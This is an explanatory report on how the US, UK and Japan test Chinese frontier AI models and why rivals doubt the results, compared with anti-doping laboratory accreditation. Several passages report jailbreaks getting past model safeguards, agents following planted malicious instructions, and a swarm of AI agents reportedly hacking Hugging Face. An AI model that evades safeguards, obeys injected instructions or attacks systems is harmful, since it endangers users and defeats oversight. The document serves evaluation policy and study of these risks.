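# Accreditation and result management for cross-border testing of frontier AI models

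## Who tests frontier AI models today, and why do rivals doubt the results?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies and governments examine them through evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities and tendencies, such as whether it can break into a simulated company network or whether it refuses a request for help with a weapon. A company may hold a model back because of the results, and a government may bar the model from government networks or cite the scores to criticize another country's AI industry.

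Such results are hard to trust when the company and the testers come from rival states. The United States and China build the world's most powerful models, and each has reasons to doubt what the other publishes about them. Other fields have dealt with similar distrust through accreditation, in which an outside body formally recognises that a laboratory is competent to do specific kinds of test, and results management, the fixed steps from a laboratory's finding to a final decision. International sport uses both in its anti-doping system, but AI testing has no equivalent that spans the two countries.

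### Developers, testers and reporters

Any published result involves a developer, which built the model; a tester, which runs the evaluation; and a reporter, which publishes the result or acts on it. One company can fill all three roles. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai claimed a 50% improvement over the previous model, GLM-5.2, on an in-house coding benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). It also claimed more than double the earlier score at exploitation (turning a software flaw into a working attack).

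A developer's own teams test a model first, and they sometimes act on the results. Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the model's weights by two weeks for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model. When a developer publishes them, as with an "open-weight" model, anyone with enough hardware can run and test the model, including competitors. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at the US company Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The finding may well be right, but Anthropic sells a rival product.

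Private evaluators test other people's models, either commercially or for research. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model. Several US laws and bills provide for licensing outside bodies of this kind as independent verification organisations.

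Governments test frontier models through their own institutes, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network dates from 2024 and was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It runs joint tests, and in July 2026 it completed its first best-practice document, which gives advice on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and logging what happened in a run. Members also test alone. UK AISI has tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 30 October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an assessment of GLM-5.3's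 ability to write attack code, as reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

China is not in the Network, but it does have testers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, assessed AI safety in 2025 and has invited Chinese companies to register for a 2026 round, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. In early 2025, China also set up the AI Safety and Development Association, which groups existing universities and laboratories, as its counterpart to the foreign institutes.

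The American institute matters most here because it has repeatedly tested Chinese models, which come from a rival country. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes that change. All the institute's published evaluations of Chinese models so far carry the name CAISI.

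NIST published the first report in the series, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* came out in May 2026. In July 2026, NIST published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which covers a joint British and American test. The most recent report, on GLM-5.3, is dated 17 September.

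| Model | Developer | Tester | Reporter | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | DeepSeek, China | CAISI, US | NIST, US | Sept 2025 | NIST |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | CAISI, US | NIST, US | May 2026 | NIST |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | CAISI, US | NIST, US | July 2026 | NIST |
| GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Z.ai and DeepSeek, China | UK AISI, UK | UK AISI, UK | 2026 | UK AISI |
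| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | UK AISI and CAISI | UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | NIST |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | CAISI, US | NIST, US | Sept 2026 | Fasano and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Anthropic, US | Anthropic, US | Sept 2026 | Fasano and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | AI Safety Institute, Japan | AI Safety Institute, Japan | Oct 2026 | 日本時事新聞 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Z.ai, China | Z.ai, China | Aug 2026 | *GLM-5.3* |
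| Chinese companies' models | Various, China | CAICT, China | CAICT, China | 2025 | ChinAI |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, for comparison | OpenAI and Anthropic, US | CAISI, US | NIST, US | May 2026 | NIST |

In eight of the eleven rows, the developer and the tester are in different countries. The sample leans towards Chinese models because their developers publish the weights, so foreign institutes can test them without asking. In every row, the reporter is in the same country as the tester, and is usually the tester itself or its parent organisation. A reader who distrusts the tester therefore can't treat the reporter as an independent source.

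### The American evaluations of Chinese models

For the September 2025 evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. Agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted malicious instructions than agents running on American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, a prompting trick for getting round refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's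 models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. NIST did not explain in the announcement how CAISI had obtained the models, though DeepSeek had published the weights of all three.

The V4 Pro evaluation is more careful and more useful. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains and concluded that the model lagged the frontier by about eight months. To turn the nine scores into a number of months, CAISI used Item Response Theory, a method from school examinations. It gives the chance that a model solves a task as σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's hidden ability, δ is the task's hidden difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI estimated the abilities from all the successes and failures, giving each domain equal weight, and put them on a scale where 400 points multiply the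 odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI then looked for the first American model with roughly the same ability as V4 Pro and found GPT-5, which was eight months old by then.

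DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. Both sets of figures can be accurate because the benchmarks differ. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and it came within three points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics benchmarks. On PortBench, a private software test built by CAISI, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a semi-private set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 79%. V4 Pro may do better on public tests because their questions, or close variants, were in its training data. Or the private tests may be harder and measure something else. Keeping PortBench private protects it from gaming, but it also prevents DeepSeek's engineers from examining the test to find out which explanation is right.

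CAISI reported that it downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers rather than using Z.ai's online service. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, and about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI measured 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

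The Kimi K3 test results came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models, though it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In September, CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 and ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues.

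Other testers broadly support the ranking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, placed GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The Japanese institute found that GLM-5.3 had more than twice its predecessor's ability to develop attack code, which fits Z.ai's own claim about exploitation. When a developer, an institute in a third country and an institute in a rival country agree, incompetence or malice at any one of them is a less likely explanation for the results. The agreement covers cyber capability but not CAISI's more political measurements, such as the count of party narratives.

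Beijing's public complaints have been about accusations of copying, not test scores. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by harvesting their output, a practice called distillation. China called the accusation "groundless", according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). This response suggests how China might react to an unwelcome test score.

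### Four grounds for doubt

A rival who dislikes a result can say that the tester is incompetent, that the tester is biased, that the tester examined a different model from the one in use, or that the reporter published only what suited it. These objections need to be considered separately, though people tend to combine them as "we don't trust them". Fixing one problem does little to fix the others. For example, an honest laboratory can still make measurement errors.

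Competence is a concern even among allies, because scores depend on how a test is set up. A tester who puts too little effort into getting a model to show the most it can do, which specialists call "elicitation", will make any model look weak. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, and without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower. NIST also acknowledges that CAISI's results on SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used software benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, in the surrounding software and in how much text a model may produce. CAISI's own results also vary a little. Its GLM-5.2 report gives that model 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9, while its Kimi K3 assessment, published the same month, gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24%.

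CAISI defends its results by noting that it reproduced the developers' GPQA-Diamond scores for both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. This rules out a broken installation, but it is weaker evidence about long agent tasks, because GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice exam. V4 Pro fell furthest behind on a quite different kind of work, and a sceptical DeepSeek engineer would want to see CAISI match a known result on that work.

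Even a neutral reader could suspect the institute of bias. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first DeepSeek evaluation, he said "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessing "adversary" systems and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards among the institute's official duties. The institute is also not well insulated from politics. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In November the Associated Press found that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

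However, CAISI has also published findings that favor Chinese models. V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly available attack of the kind that had worked against DeepSeek's models a year earlier. Publishing these results suggests that CAISI's staff report what they find. But an American agency can gain from a low score, which shows that China is behind, and from a high one, which shows that Chinese models are dangerous. A Chinese reader can therefore find a motive behind any score, however well the staff behave.

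Doubt about whether the tester had the right model depends heavily on how the developer releases it. Anybody could download the same GLM-5.2 files as CAISI, so the doubt is relatively weak in that case, but some remains. CAISI ran a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users, and it warned that tests through Z.ai's online service might give different results, above all on safeguards. The downloaded files also have to be intact, and in July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, the platform CAISI had used.

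Tests of American closed models are much harder to repeat. CAISI reached these models through online services and, for its comparisons with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, measured their capabilities with some safeguards switched off. The public cannot get that configuration, so a laboratory in Beijing cannot repeat that half of the comparison. Limited access also restricted testing of Kimi K3 before its weights were published. The two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark.

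Selective reporting can happen through the choice of benchmarks within an evaluation or the choice of models across evaluations. DeepSeek featured benchmarks on which V4 Pro kept up, while CAISI featured others on which it did not. CAISI says it committed to its list before seeing any results, a claim that would be more credible if an outsider held a dated copy. On NIST's list of CAISI news, every assessment of a particular model since September 2025 concerns a Chinese one, with American models included only for comparison. This choice follows public policy, since the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Even so, the public record shows American models' faults only in comparisons with Chinese models.

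The supply of published results may also be shrinking. The Associated Press reports that CAISSI "has stopped publishing its research", in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News. That is too broad, because CAISSI has a draft guide out for public comment until February 2027, but the latest test results on NIST's list are from September's assessment of GLM-5.3. Some withholding is legitimate. In a paper for the Network, which UK AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or cheat on a test. Outsiders then have to judge whether missing information was withheld to protect the public or to protect the institute reporting the results.

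### Where the US–China talks stand

Judging by their public statements, the US and Chinese governments have not yet discussed any of these doubts with each other. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September, after meeting Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue now existed and might next meet in two months. He also said that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work.

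A notification system is attractive because it would require little of the US and China. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides would need only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, without first establishing strategic trust. Sun suggested named contacts, a common way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. The precedents are discouraging. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks an alert system is easily achievable but doubts whether the two countries would use it effectively. The plan does not yet include the private companies that build the models.

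An alert also differs from a test result because the sender decides when to warn the other side, and does so after something has already gone wrong. An evaluation is supposed to reveal a danger beforehand, including one that the developer's government would prefer to keep quiet. If the dialogue produces a shared classification of incidents, that could be a first step towards agreed danger thresholds for tests, but nobody has announced such a plan.

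### Why compare AI testing with anti-doping?

Sport has faced this problem for decades and divides the work among several bodies. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and the Olympic movement fund jointly, writes the rules and accredits the laboratories. Its revised Code and standards, approved on 5 December 2025, take effect on 1 January 2027. Anti-doping organisations, which are national agencies, sports federations and event organisers, decide whom to test, collect the samples and pursue the cases. Accredited laboratories analyse the samples and report the results. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne hears most international appeals, including those WADA brings against national bodies it considers too lenient. The parallel with AI is an inference from how the two systems work, since published writing on AI testing has not developed it at any length. It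 seems fair because the conflict of interest is similar. A national agency tests its own country's athletes, whose government may badly want medals, and the athletes they beat must still accept the result. AI testing would be in the same position if CAISI's tests of American models had to satisfy Beijing and CAICT's tests of Chinese models had to satisfy Washington.

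## How is an anti-doping laboratory accredited and checked?

Anti-doping organisations must send athletes' samples to a laboratory that WADA has accredited. A national agency can choose among these laboratories, but it can't set one up on its own terms. There were 32 in May 2025, according to The Citizen's *Wada decision leaves Africa with no anti-doping testing centres*. WADA accredited another, in Shanghai, on 2 December 2025, so there are now 33 unless others have since been added or removed. Shanghai's is China's second, after Beijing's, and only the United States, Germany and Spain already had two, according to China Daily's *Shanghai Anti-Doping Lab earns WADA accreditation* (2025). The United States and China, which doubt each other's AI tests, therefore each have two drug-testing laboratories accredited by WADA.

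### From applicant to accredited laboratory

WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2025), part of the 2027 revision, sets out the entry rules. A laboratory goes through four stages: applicant, candidate, probationary and accredited.

A laboratory can apply for WADA accreditation only if its country runs an anti-doping programme that complies with WADA's rules, has ratified the UNESCO convention against doping and has paid its yearly contribution to WADA. The laboratory's host, such as a university or hospital, must guarantee in writing that it will provide money, space and staff for at least three years. Anti-doping organisations must also guarantee in writing a combined 3,000 samples a year, at least 2,500 of them urine, because WADA considers that a laboratory needs regular work to stay proficient. The host country's own programme previously had to collect that many, but WADA's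 *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* explains that WADA dropped this condition to help small countries in underserved regions. WADA's Executive Committee can still reject a laboratory that meets every condition, either because the region doesn't need another one or for any other reason.

If the committee agrees, the laboratory becomes a candidate and pays a fee. It has eight weeks to describe its funding, staff, security, computer systems, instruments and test methods. WADA also asks whether customs law lets the laboratory ship samples abroad, which is necessary for anyone there to check its work. The candidate signs a mentoring agreement with an accredited laboratory and fills in a questionnaire about its independence. Then it sits a first exam of at least ten samples, with results due in 20 days, and WADA's assessors visit. A candidate that hasn't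 completed these steps in three years normally has to start again.

A probationary laboratory analyses at least 15 more test samples over about a year. It must also start two research projects, take out liability insurance of at least $2 million a year and obtain accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the general international standard for testing laboratories. For its final test, it analyses at least another 15 samples and must report the results within seven days of opening them, because WADA wants to see whether it can manage many samples at once. The assessors also visit again, and the time limit is again three years.

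By the end of this process, the laboratory has analysed at least 40 samples whose contents WADA already knew. The laboratory knew that each one was a test. This is hard to avoid because candidate and probationary laboratories may not analyse athletes' samples for anti-doping organisations, so they have no routine anti-doping work in which an examiner could hide a test.

During its first year of accreditation, a laboratory must get a second opinion from another laboratory before it reports an adverse finding (the detection of a prohibited substance or method). After that, it must maintain its volume of 3,000 samples, publish a peer-reviewed paper at least every two years and admit WADA's assessors, who may come without notice in exceptional cases. WADA renews the certificate annually.

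The laboratory must also be independent. No anti-doping organisation, sports body or sports ministry may run it, although it may take money from any of them, and it must control its own budget, hiring, testing and reporting. The ban on government ties covers only bodies responsible for sport, so a laboratory can still belong to another part of the state, such as a public university. A separate clause forbids interference by anyone. But before accreditation, WADA checks independence mainly through a questionnaire and supporting documents, which are unlikely to reveal that a government is putting pressure on a laboratory.

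### Two layers of approval

Each laboratory needs approval from both WADA and an accreditation body, usually a national one. The accreditation body sends assessors to check the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025. They approve particular methods, which make up the laboratory's "scope". A laboratory with a flexible scope can add a new drug to an approved method without going back to the assessors, which is useful when new drugs keep appearing. If a method is new to anti-doping altogether, the laboratory needs both WADA's approval and an extension of its scope.

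WADA restricts which accreditation bodies a laboratory can use. The body must belong to the Global Accreditation Cooperation, an international association, and must have signed its mutual recognition arrangement, under which members accept results from laboratories that other members have accredited. Otherwise, it must belong to one of six approved regional associations. The body can be in a different country from the laboratory. For example, Australia's national body accredits the Tokyo laboratory.

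WADA's own approval covers what a general standard leaves out, including which substances to look for, when to report them and how the laboratory performs on WADA's test samples. At least one of the accreditation body's assessors must be trained in WADA's standard, and WADA asks for a summary of their report. In a 2021 statement carried by AIMS, an alliance of sports federations, WADA said this "dual accreditation process" helps it find problems quickly.

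A laboratory can lose WADA's approval and keep its ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation. When WADA suspended the laboratory in Bloemfontein, South Africa, in March 2024, its host, the University of the Free State, announced that the staff would continue their ISO/IEC 17025 work and refer WADA's samples elsewhere. The reverse is less likely, since losing ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation is a ground for WADA to suspend a laboratory. Two sets of assessors should probably reassure a suspicious foreigner more than one, because a government would have to mislead both. However, both sets visit the same building and read the same records, so a well-hidden fraud could get past them.

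### Announced tests and hidden ones

Accredited laboratories keep taking proficiency tests, in which they analyse material whose correct result the examiner knows. WADA calls its programme the External Quality Assessment Scheme. The detailed rules are in WADA's *ISL* (2021), the version of the laboratory standard that applies until the end of 2026. From January 2027, WADA will keep them in two technical documents, which it can revise more easily.

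The laboratory knows what is in an open sample, which WADA uses only for teaching. It knows that a blind sample is a test from WADA but not what the sample contains, and it doesn't know that a double-blind sample is a test. Each laboratory gets at least 15 blind and five double-blind samples a year. The blind samples come in three rounds of five, and another two or three samples a year are for teaching, according to a 2023 talk by Juris Meija of Canada's National Research Council and Osquel Barroso of WADA, *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework*.

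WADA gets double-blind samples into a laboratory's routine work by having an anti-doping organisation deliver them as though they came from athletes. Both the packaging and the urine must resemble those of a real sample. Adding a drug to clean urine doesn't reproduce the mix of compounds the body makes as it breaks the drug down, so WADA prefers urine from volunteers who have taken the drug in a controlled study. Some of its test samples contain nothing prohibited, and others contain substances that dilute the urine or mask a drug.

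WADA bans the obvious ways for a laboratory to cheat on an announced test. Staff may not tune their instruments specially for it, and they may not discuss a blind sample with another laboratory until every laboratory has reported its results. A laboratory that breaks the second rule can lose its accreditation, and the 2027 standard explicitly makes collusion a breach of the laboratories' code of ethics. Laboratories may consult one another about double-blind samples, because they do so with difficult real samples. WADA evidently expects some laboratories to recognise a double-blind sample as a test, and it forbids them to tell the others.

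For most drugs, the laboratory is right if it correctly reports whether the drug is there. For drugs with a permitted level, it takes three measurements and WADA scores their average:

z = (ȳ − ŷ) / σ

Here ȳ is the laboratory's average, ŷ is the correct value and σ is the spread against which WADA measures the laboratory's error. Suppose the correct value is 100 units and σ is 10. A laboratory that reports 115 scores 1.5, which is acceptable. One that reports 125 scores 2.5 and has to investigate itself. One that reports 130 scores 3 and has 15 days to tell WADA the cause and the remedy. The same applies if it reports 70. The decision limit is the level a measurement must exceed before the laboratory reports a finding. When the correct value is close to this limit, WADA doesn't treat a result on the wrong side as false if the score is within 3.

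This marking may be too generous. In the first round of 2023, laboratories submitted 1,350 measurements and none scored 3 or worse. If their errors had followed a bell curve with the spread that WADA assumed, three or four such scores would have been expected by chance. Meija and Barroso also took this as a sign that the scoring was conservative. They proposed a statistical model that separates a laboratory's consistent bias from its random error. Using it for one steroid, they found four laboratories with a significant bias, two of which the conventional analysis had also found.

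Outright mistakes earn penalty points, whether they happen on test samples or real ones. The 2021 scale is as follows:

| Mistake | Initial points | If the laboratory reports it first | If it fixes the cause in time | Lowest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive that led to a penalty for an athlete | 20 | no reduction | no reduction | 20 |
| Other false positive, technical error | 20 | −5 | −10 | 5 |
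| Other false positive, clerical error | 15 | −5 | −10 | 0 |
| Missed substance | 10 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

A laboratory that admits an error receives fewer penalty points, except in announced tests, where WADA already knows the correct answer. After a false positive that did not harm an athlete, a laboratory can resume testing only if it has no more than 30 penalty points from the past 12 months.

A technical false positive initially carries twice as many penalty points as a missed drug, which makes sense if the aim is to protect innocent athletes. A rival country would worry more about missed drugs, because it wants to know whether the other side's laboratory overlooks things, and a laboratory can reduce its points for a missed drug to zero. The 2027 standard partly addresses this by counting mistakes as well as points. Three unrelated missed substances in WADA's tests within 12 months, or two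 unrelated false positives, are enough for its experts to recommend a penalty, even if the laboratory has corrected every mistake.

### Restriction, suspension and revocation

WADA can impose three penalties. The mildest is a restriction, which stops a laboratory from using one method or testing for one class of drugs, so another laboratory has to do that work. WADA normally keeps this for faults in specialised tests. If the fault affects the standard tests run on every sample, WADA suspends the laboratory, which must then stop all anti-doping analysis except some blood work that WADA may allow. A restriction or suspension lasts up to six months at first, and WADA can extend it to a year. The most severe penalty is revocation, after which the laboratory has to apply for accreditation again.

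WADA's Laboratory Expert Advisory Group recommends a penalty. The chair of the Executive Committee decides on restrictions and suspensions, and the whole committee decides on revocations. A laboratory can usually put its case to the experts and then challenge their recommendation before a disciplinary committee. It doesn't get that hearing if it has reached the maximum number of points, or if it reported a false positive that harmed an athlete and then failed to fix the cause in time. With or without that hearing, it has 21 days to appeal WADA's decision to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, unless it has accepted the penalty. A suspension starts at once, and the laboratory pays to move the affected samples elsewhere.

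The 2027 standard is more lenient in one respect. Under the 2021 version, a false positive that led to a penalty for an athlete brought an immediate recommendation to suspend or restrict the laboratory. From January, the laboratory must stop the affected work immediately, but WADA's experts will recommend penalizing the laboratory only if it doesn't fix the problem in time.

The laboratories have repeatedly objected to how WADA judges them. The World Association of Anti-Doping Scientists, commenting for the laboratories on a draft standard, called for fundamental changes to the rules on proficiency tests and on evaluating mistakes (WADA, 2019). WADA revised its scoring system in 2019. In its summary of the changes, WADA (2019) promised a "transparent and balanced" procedure with penalties proportionate to the fault, and it added procedural rules for the disciplinary committee.

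Those rules give a laboratory a fairer hearing, but WADA still holds most of the power. It writes the standard, sets and marks the tests, and appoints the disciplinary committee, whose conclusion is only a recommendation. The only outside body in the process is the Court of Arbitration for Sport. Outsiders cannot demand to see a laboratory's proficiency-test results, so a foreign government has to rely on WADA's assurance that the laboratory is passing. This is acceptable only if the government trusts WADA more than it trusts the laboratory's home country.

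### Bloemfontein, New Delhi and Madrid

WADA suspended the Bloemfontein laboratory on 2 May 2016, revoked its accreditation on 31 July 2017 and restored it on 21 September 2018. Throughout that time the laboratory kept its approval for one kind of blood analysis, while laboratories in Europe and elsewhere tested the urine samples, according to the University of the Free State's *South African Doping Control Laboratory regains WADA accreditation* (2018).

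The second round began in 2023, when WADA restricted the laboratory's use of a method that distinguishes synthetic steroids from the body's own by their carbon isotopes. Daily Maverick's *World anti-doping body slaps six-month suspension on SA's only testing lab* reported that WADA suspended the laboratory for six months on 1 March 2024, on the advice of the expert group, for "multiple non-conformities" with the standard. WADA later extended the suspension to a year, according to SwimSwam's *WADA Revokes Accreditation For Africa's Only Testing Lab*. On 16 May 2025, WADA announced that it had revoked the accreditation because the laboratory had not managed to fix the faults.

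That left Africa without an accredited laboratory. AP's *Africa's only anti-doping lab has status revoked by WADA for testing flaws* (2025) lists India, Qatar, Portugal, Spain and Turkey as places that can test African samples instead. South Africa's anti-doping institute had already been sending samples abroad since the suspension. It said then that it would not have to reduce testing, though results took a few days longer. Because samples could be shipped to other laboratories, WADA was evidently willing to leave the continent without one rather than keep a laboratory it considered unreliable.

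New Delhi's case began similarly but ended better. In August 2019 WADA suspended India's National Dope Testing Laboratory for six months after a site visit found that it did not meet the standard. The faults included its carbon-isotope testing. WADA extended the suspension and did not restore the accreditation until December 2021. India's place on AP's list shows that a laboratory can test other countries' athletes after recovering from a long suspension.

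WADA suspended the Madrid laboratory on 6 June 2016 because it had declared Spain's national anti-doping agency non-compliant in March (WADA, 2016). The rules then in force tied a laboratory's accreditation to the compliance of its country's agency, and WADA did not allege any error by the laboratory itself. Four days before the suspension, WADA had introduced an exception for laboratories that got at least 60% of their samples from organisations other than their national agency. Madrid got 69% of its samples from the Spanish agency, so it didn't qualify. Spain's other laboratory, in Barcelona, kept its accreditation.

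Madrid's suspension put pressure on Spain but gave no information about the quality of the laboratory's work. An outsider who saw only that the laboratory was suspended could easily have concluded that its results were wrong. WADA seems to have moved away from this approach. In the 2027 standard, a compliant national programme is a condition of applying for accreditation, but the national anti-doping agency's non-compliance is not among the listed grounds for suspension. If a laboratory falls below 3,000 samples because WADA has declared an agency non-compliant, WADA can let it keep its accreditation and send it extra test samples to maintain its skills.

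### Competence and honesty

These checks give good evidence that a laboratory is competent. It has repeatedly found the right drugs in samples prepared by somebody else, and WADA has shown that it will remove laboratories that can't do this. Double-blind samples add evidence about the laboratory's everyday work, because staff can't make a special effort for a test they don't know about.

Results on WADA's double-blind samples are much weaker evidence of a laboratory's honesty than of its competence, because a corrupt laboratory can choose which positives to hide. Samples arrive under code numbers, and if an official secretly passes on the numbers that belong to the country's best athletes, the staff can hide only those positives. They still report WADA's test samples correctly, so the laboratory gets full marks. The Moscow laboratory held WADA's accreditation while it was covering up positive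 tests. A laboratory that hid positives at random would be easier to catch. Suppose it hid one in ten, and all five of its double-blind samples in a year contained a drug. The chance that it would hide at least one of those is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so WADA would probably catch it within two years.

Taking real samples that a laboratory has already analysed and testing them again elsewhere can expose a laboratory that lied about a sample, provided nobody has changed what is in the bottle. WADA has the power to do this, including during an unannounced visit, and to choose the second laboratory. Retesting is a better check than adding more double-blind samples, which would do little about this problem.

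## Could AI evaluators be accredited in the same way?

Nobody can yet accredit an AI evaluator as WADA accredits a drug laboratory. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, reviewed the American plans and concluded that neither the criteria nor the institutions for such accreditation exist. Several US states have nevertheless passed laws on independent verification organisations, but most of these laws leave open how to assess a verifier's competence.

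### What the US laws and bills require

California comes closest to an accreditation scheme. The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming a verifier and the procedure for suspending one. That deadline applies to the agency, although Kalkar and colleagues describe it as the verifiers' deadline. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency could add a practical exam, but the statute doesn't require one. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. The main incentive to do so is that a completed audit counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if somebody sues over harm from an AI system.

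Illinois is the first state to require developers to undergo a yearly outside audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The requirement starts in 2028 and covers developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is not much for companies of that size.

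The Illinois Senate's engrossed text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. No agency decides who meets this requirement, so in practice the developer makes the first judgement. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the statute, mainly by publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk and following it, rather than how dangerous a model is. An auditor could apparently do this without testing any models.

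Connecticut will run a pilot with at most five verifiers from October 2027 to March 2031. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, metrics and targets. Two approved verifiers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model without either having made a mistake. That is reasonable in a pilot meant to show which definitions work, but it would give a foreign government little to rely on. One good idea in the Act, which the other states lack, is that the state can withdraw a verifier's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to guard against, and the harm exposes a serious weakness in the verifier's methods.

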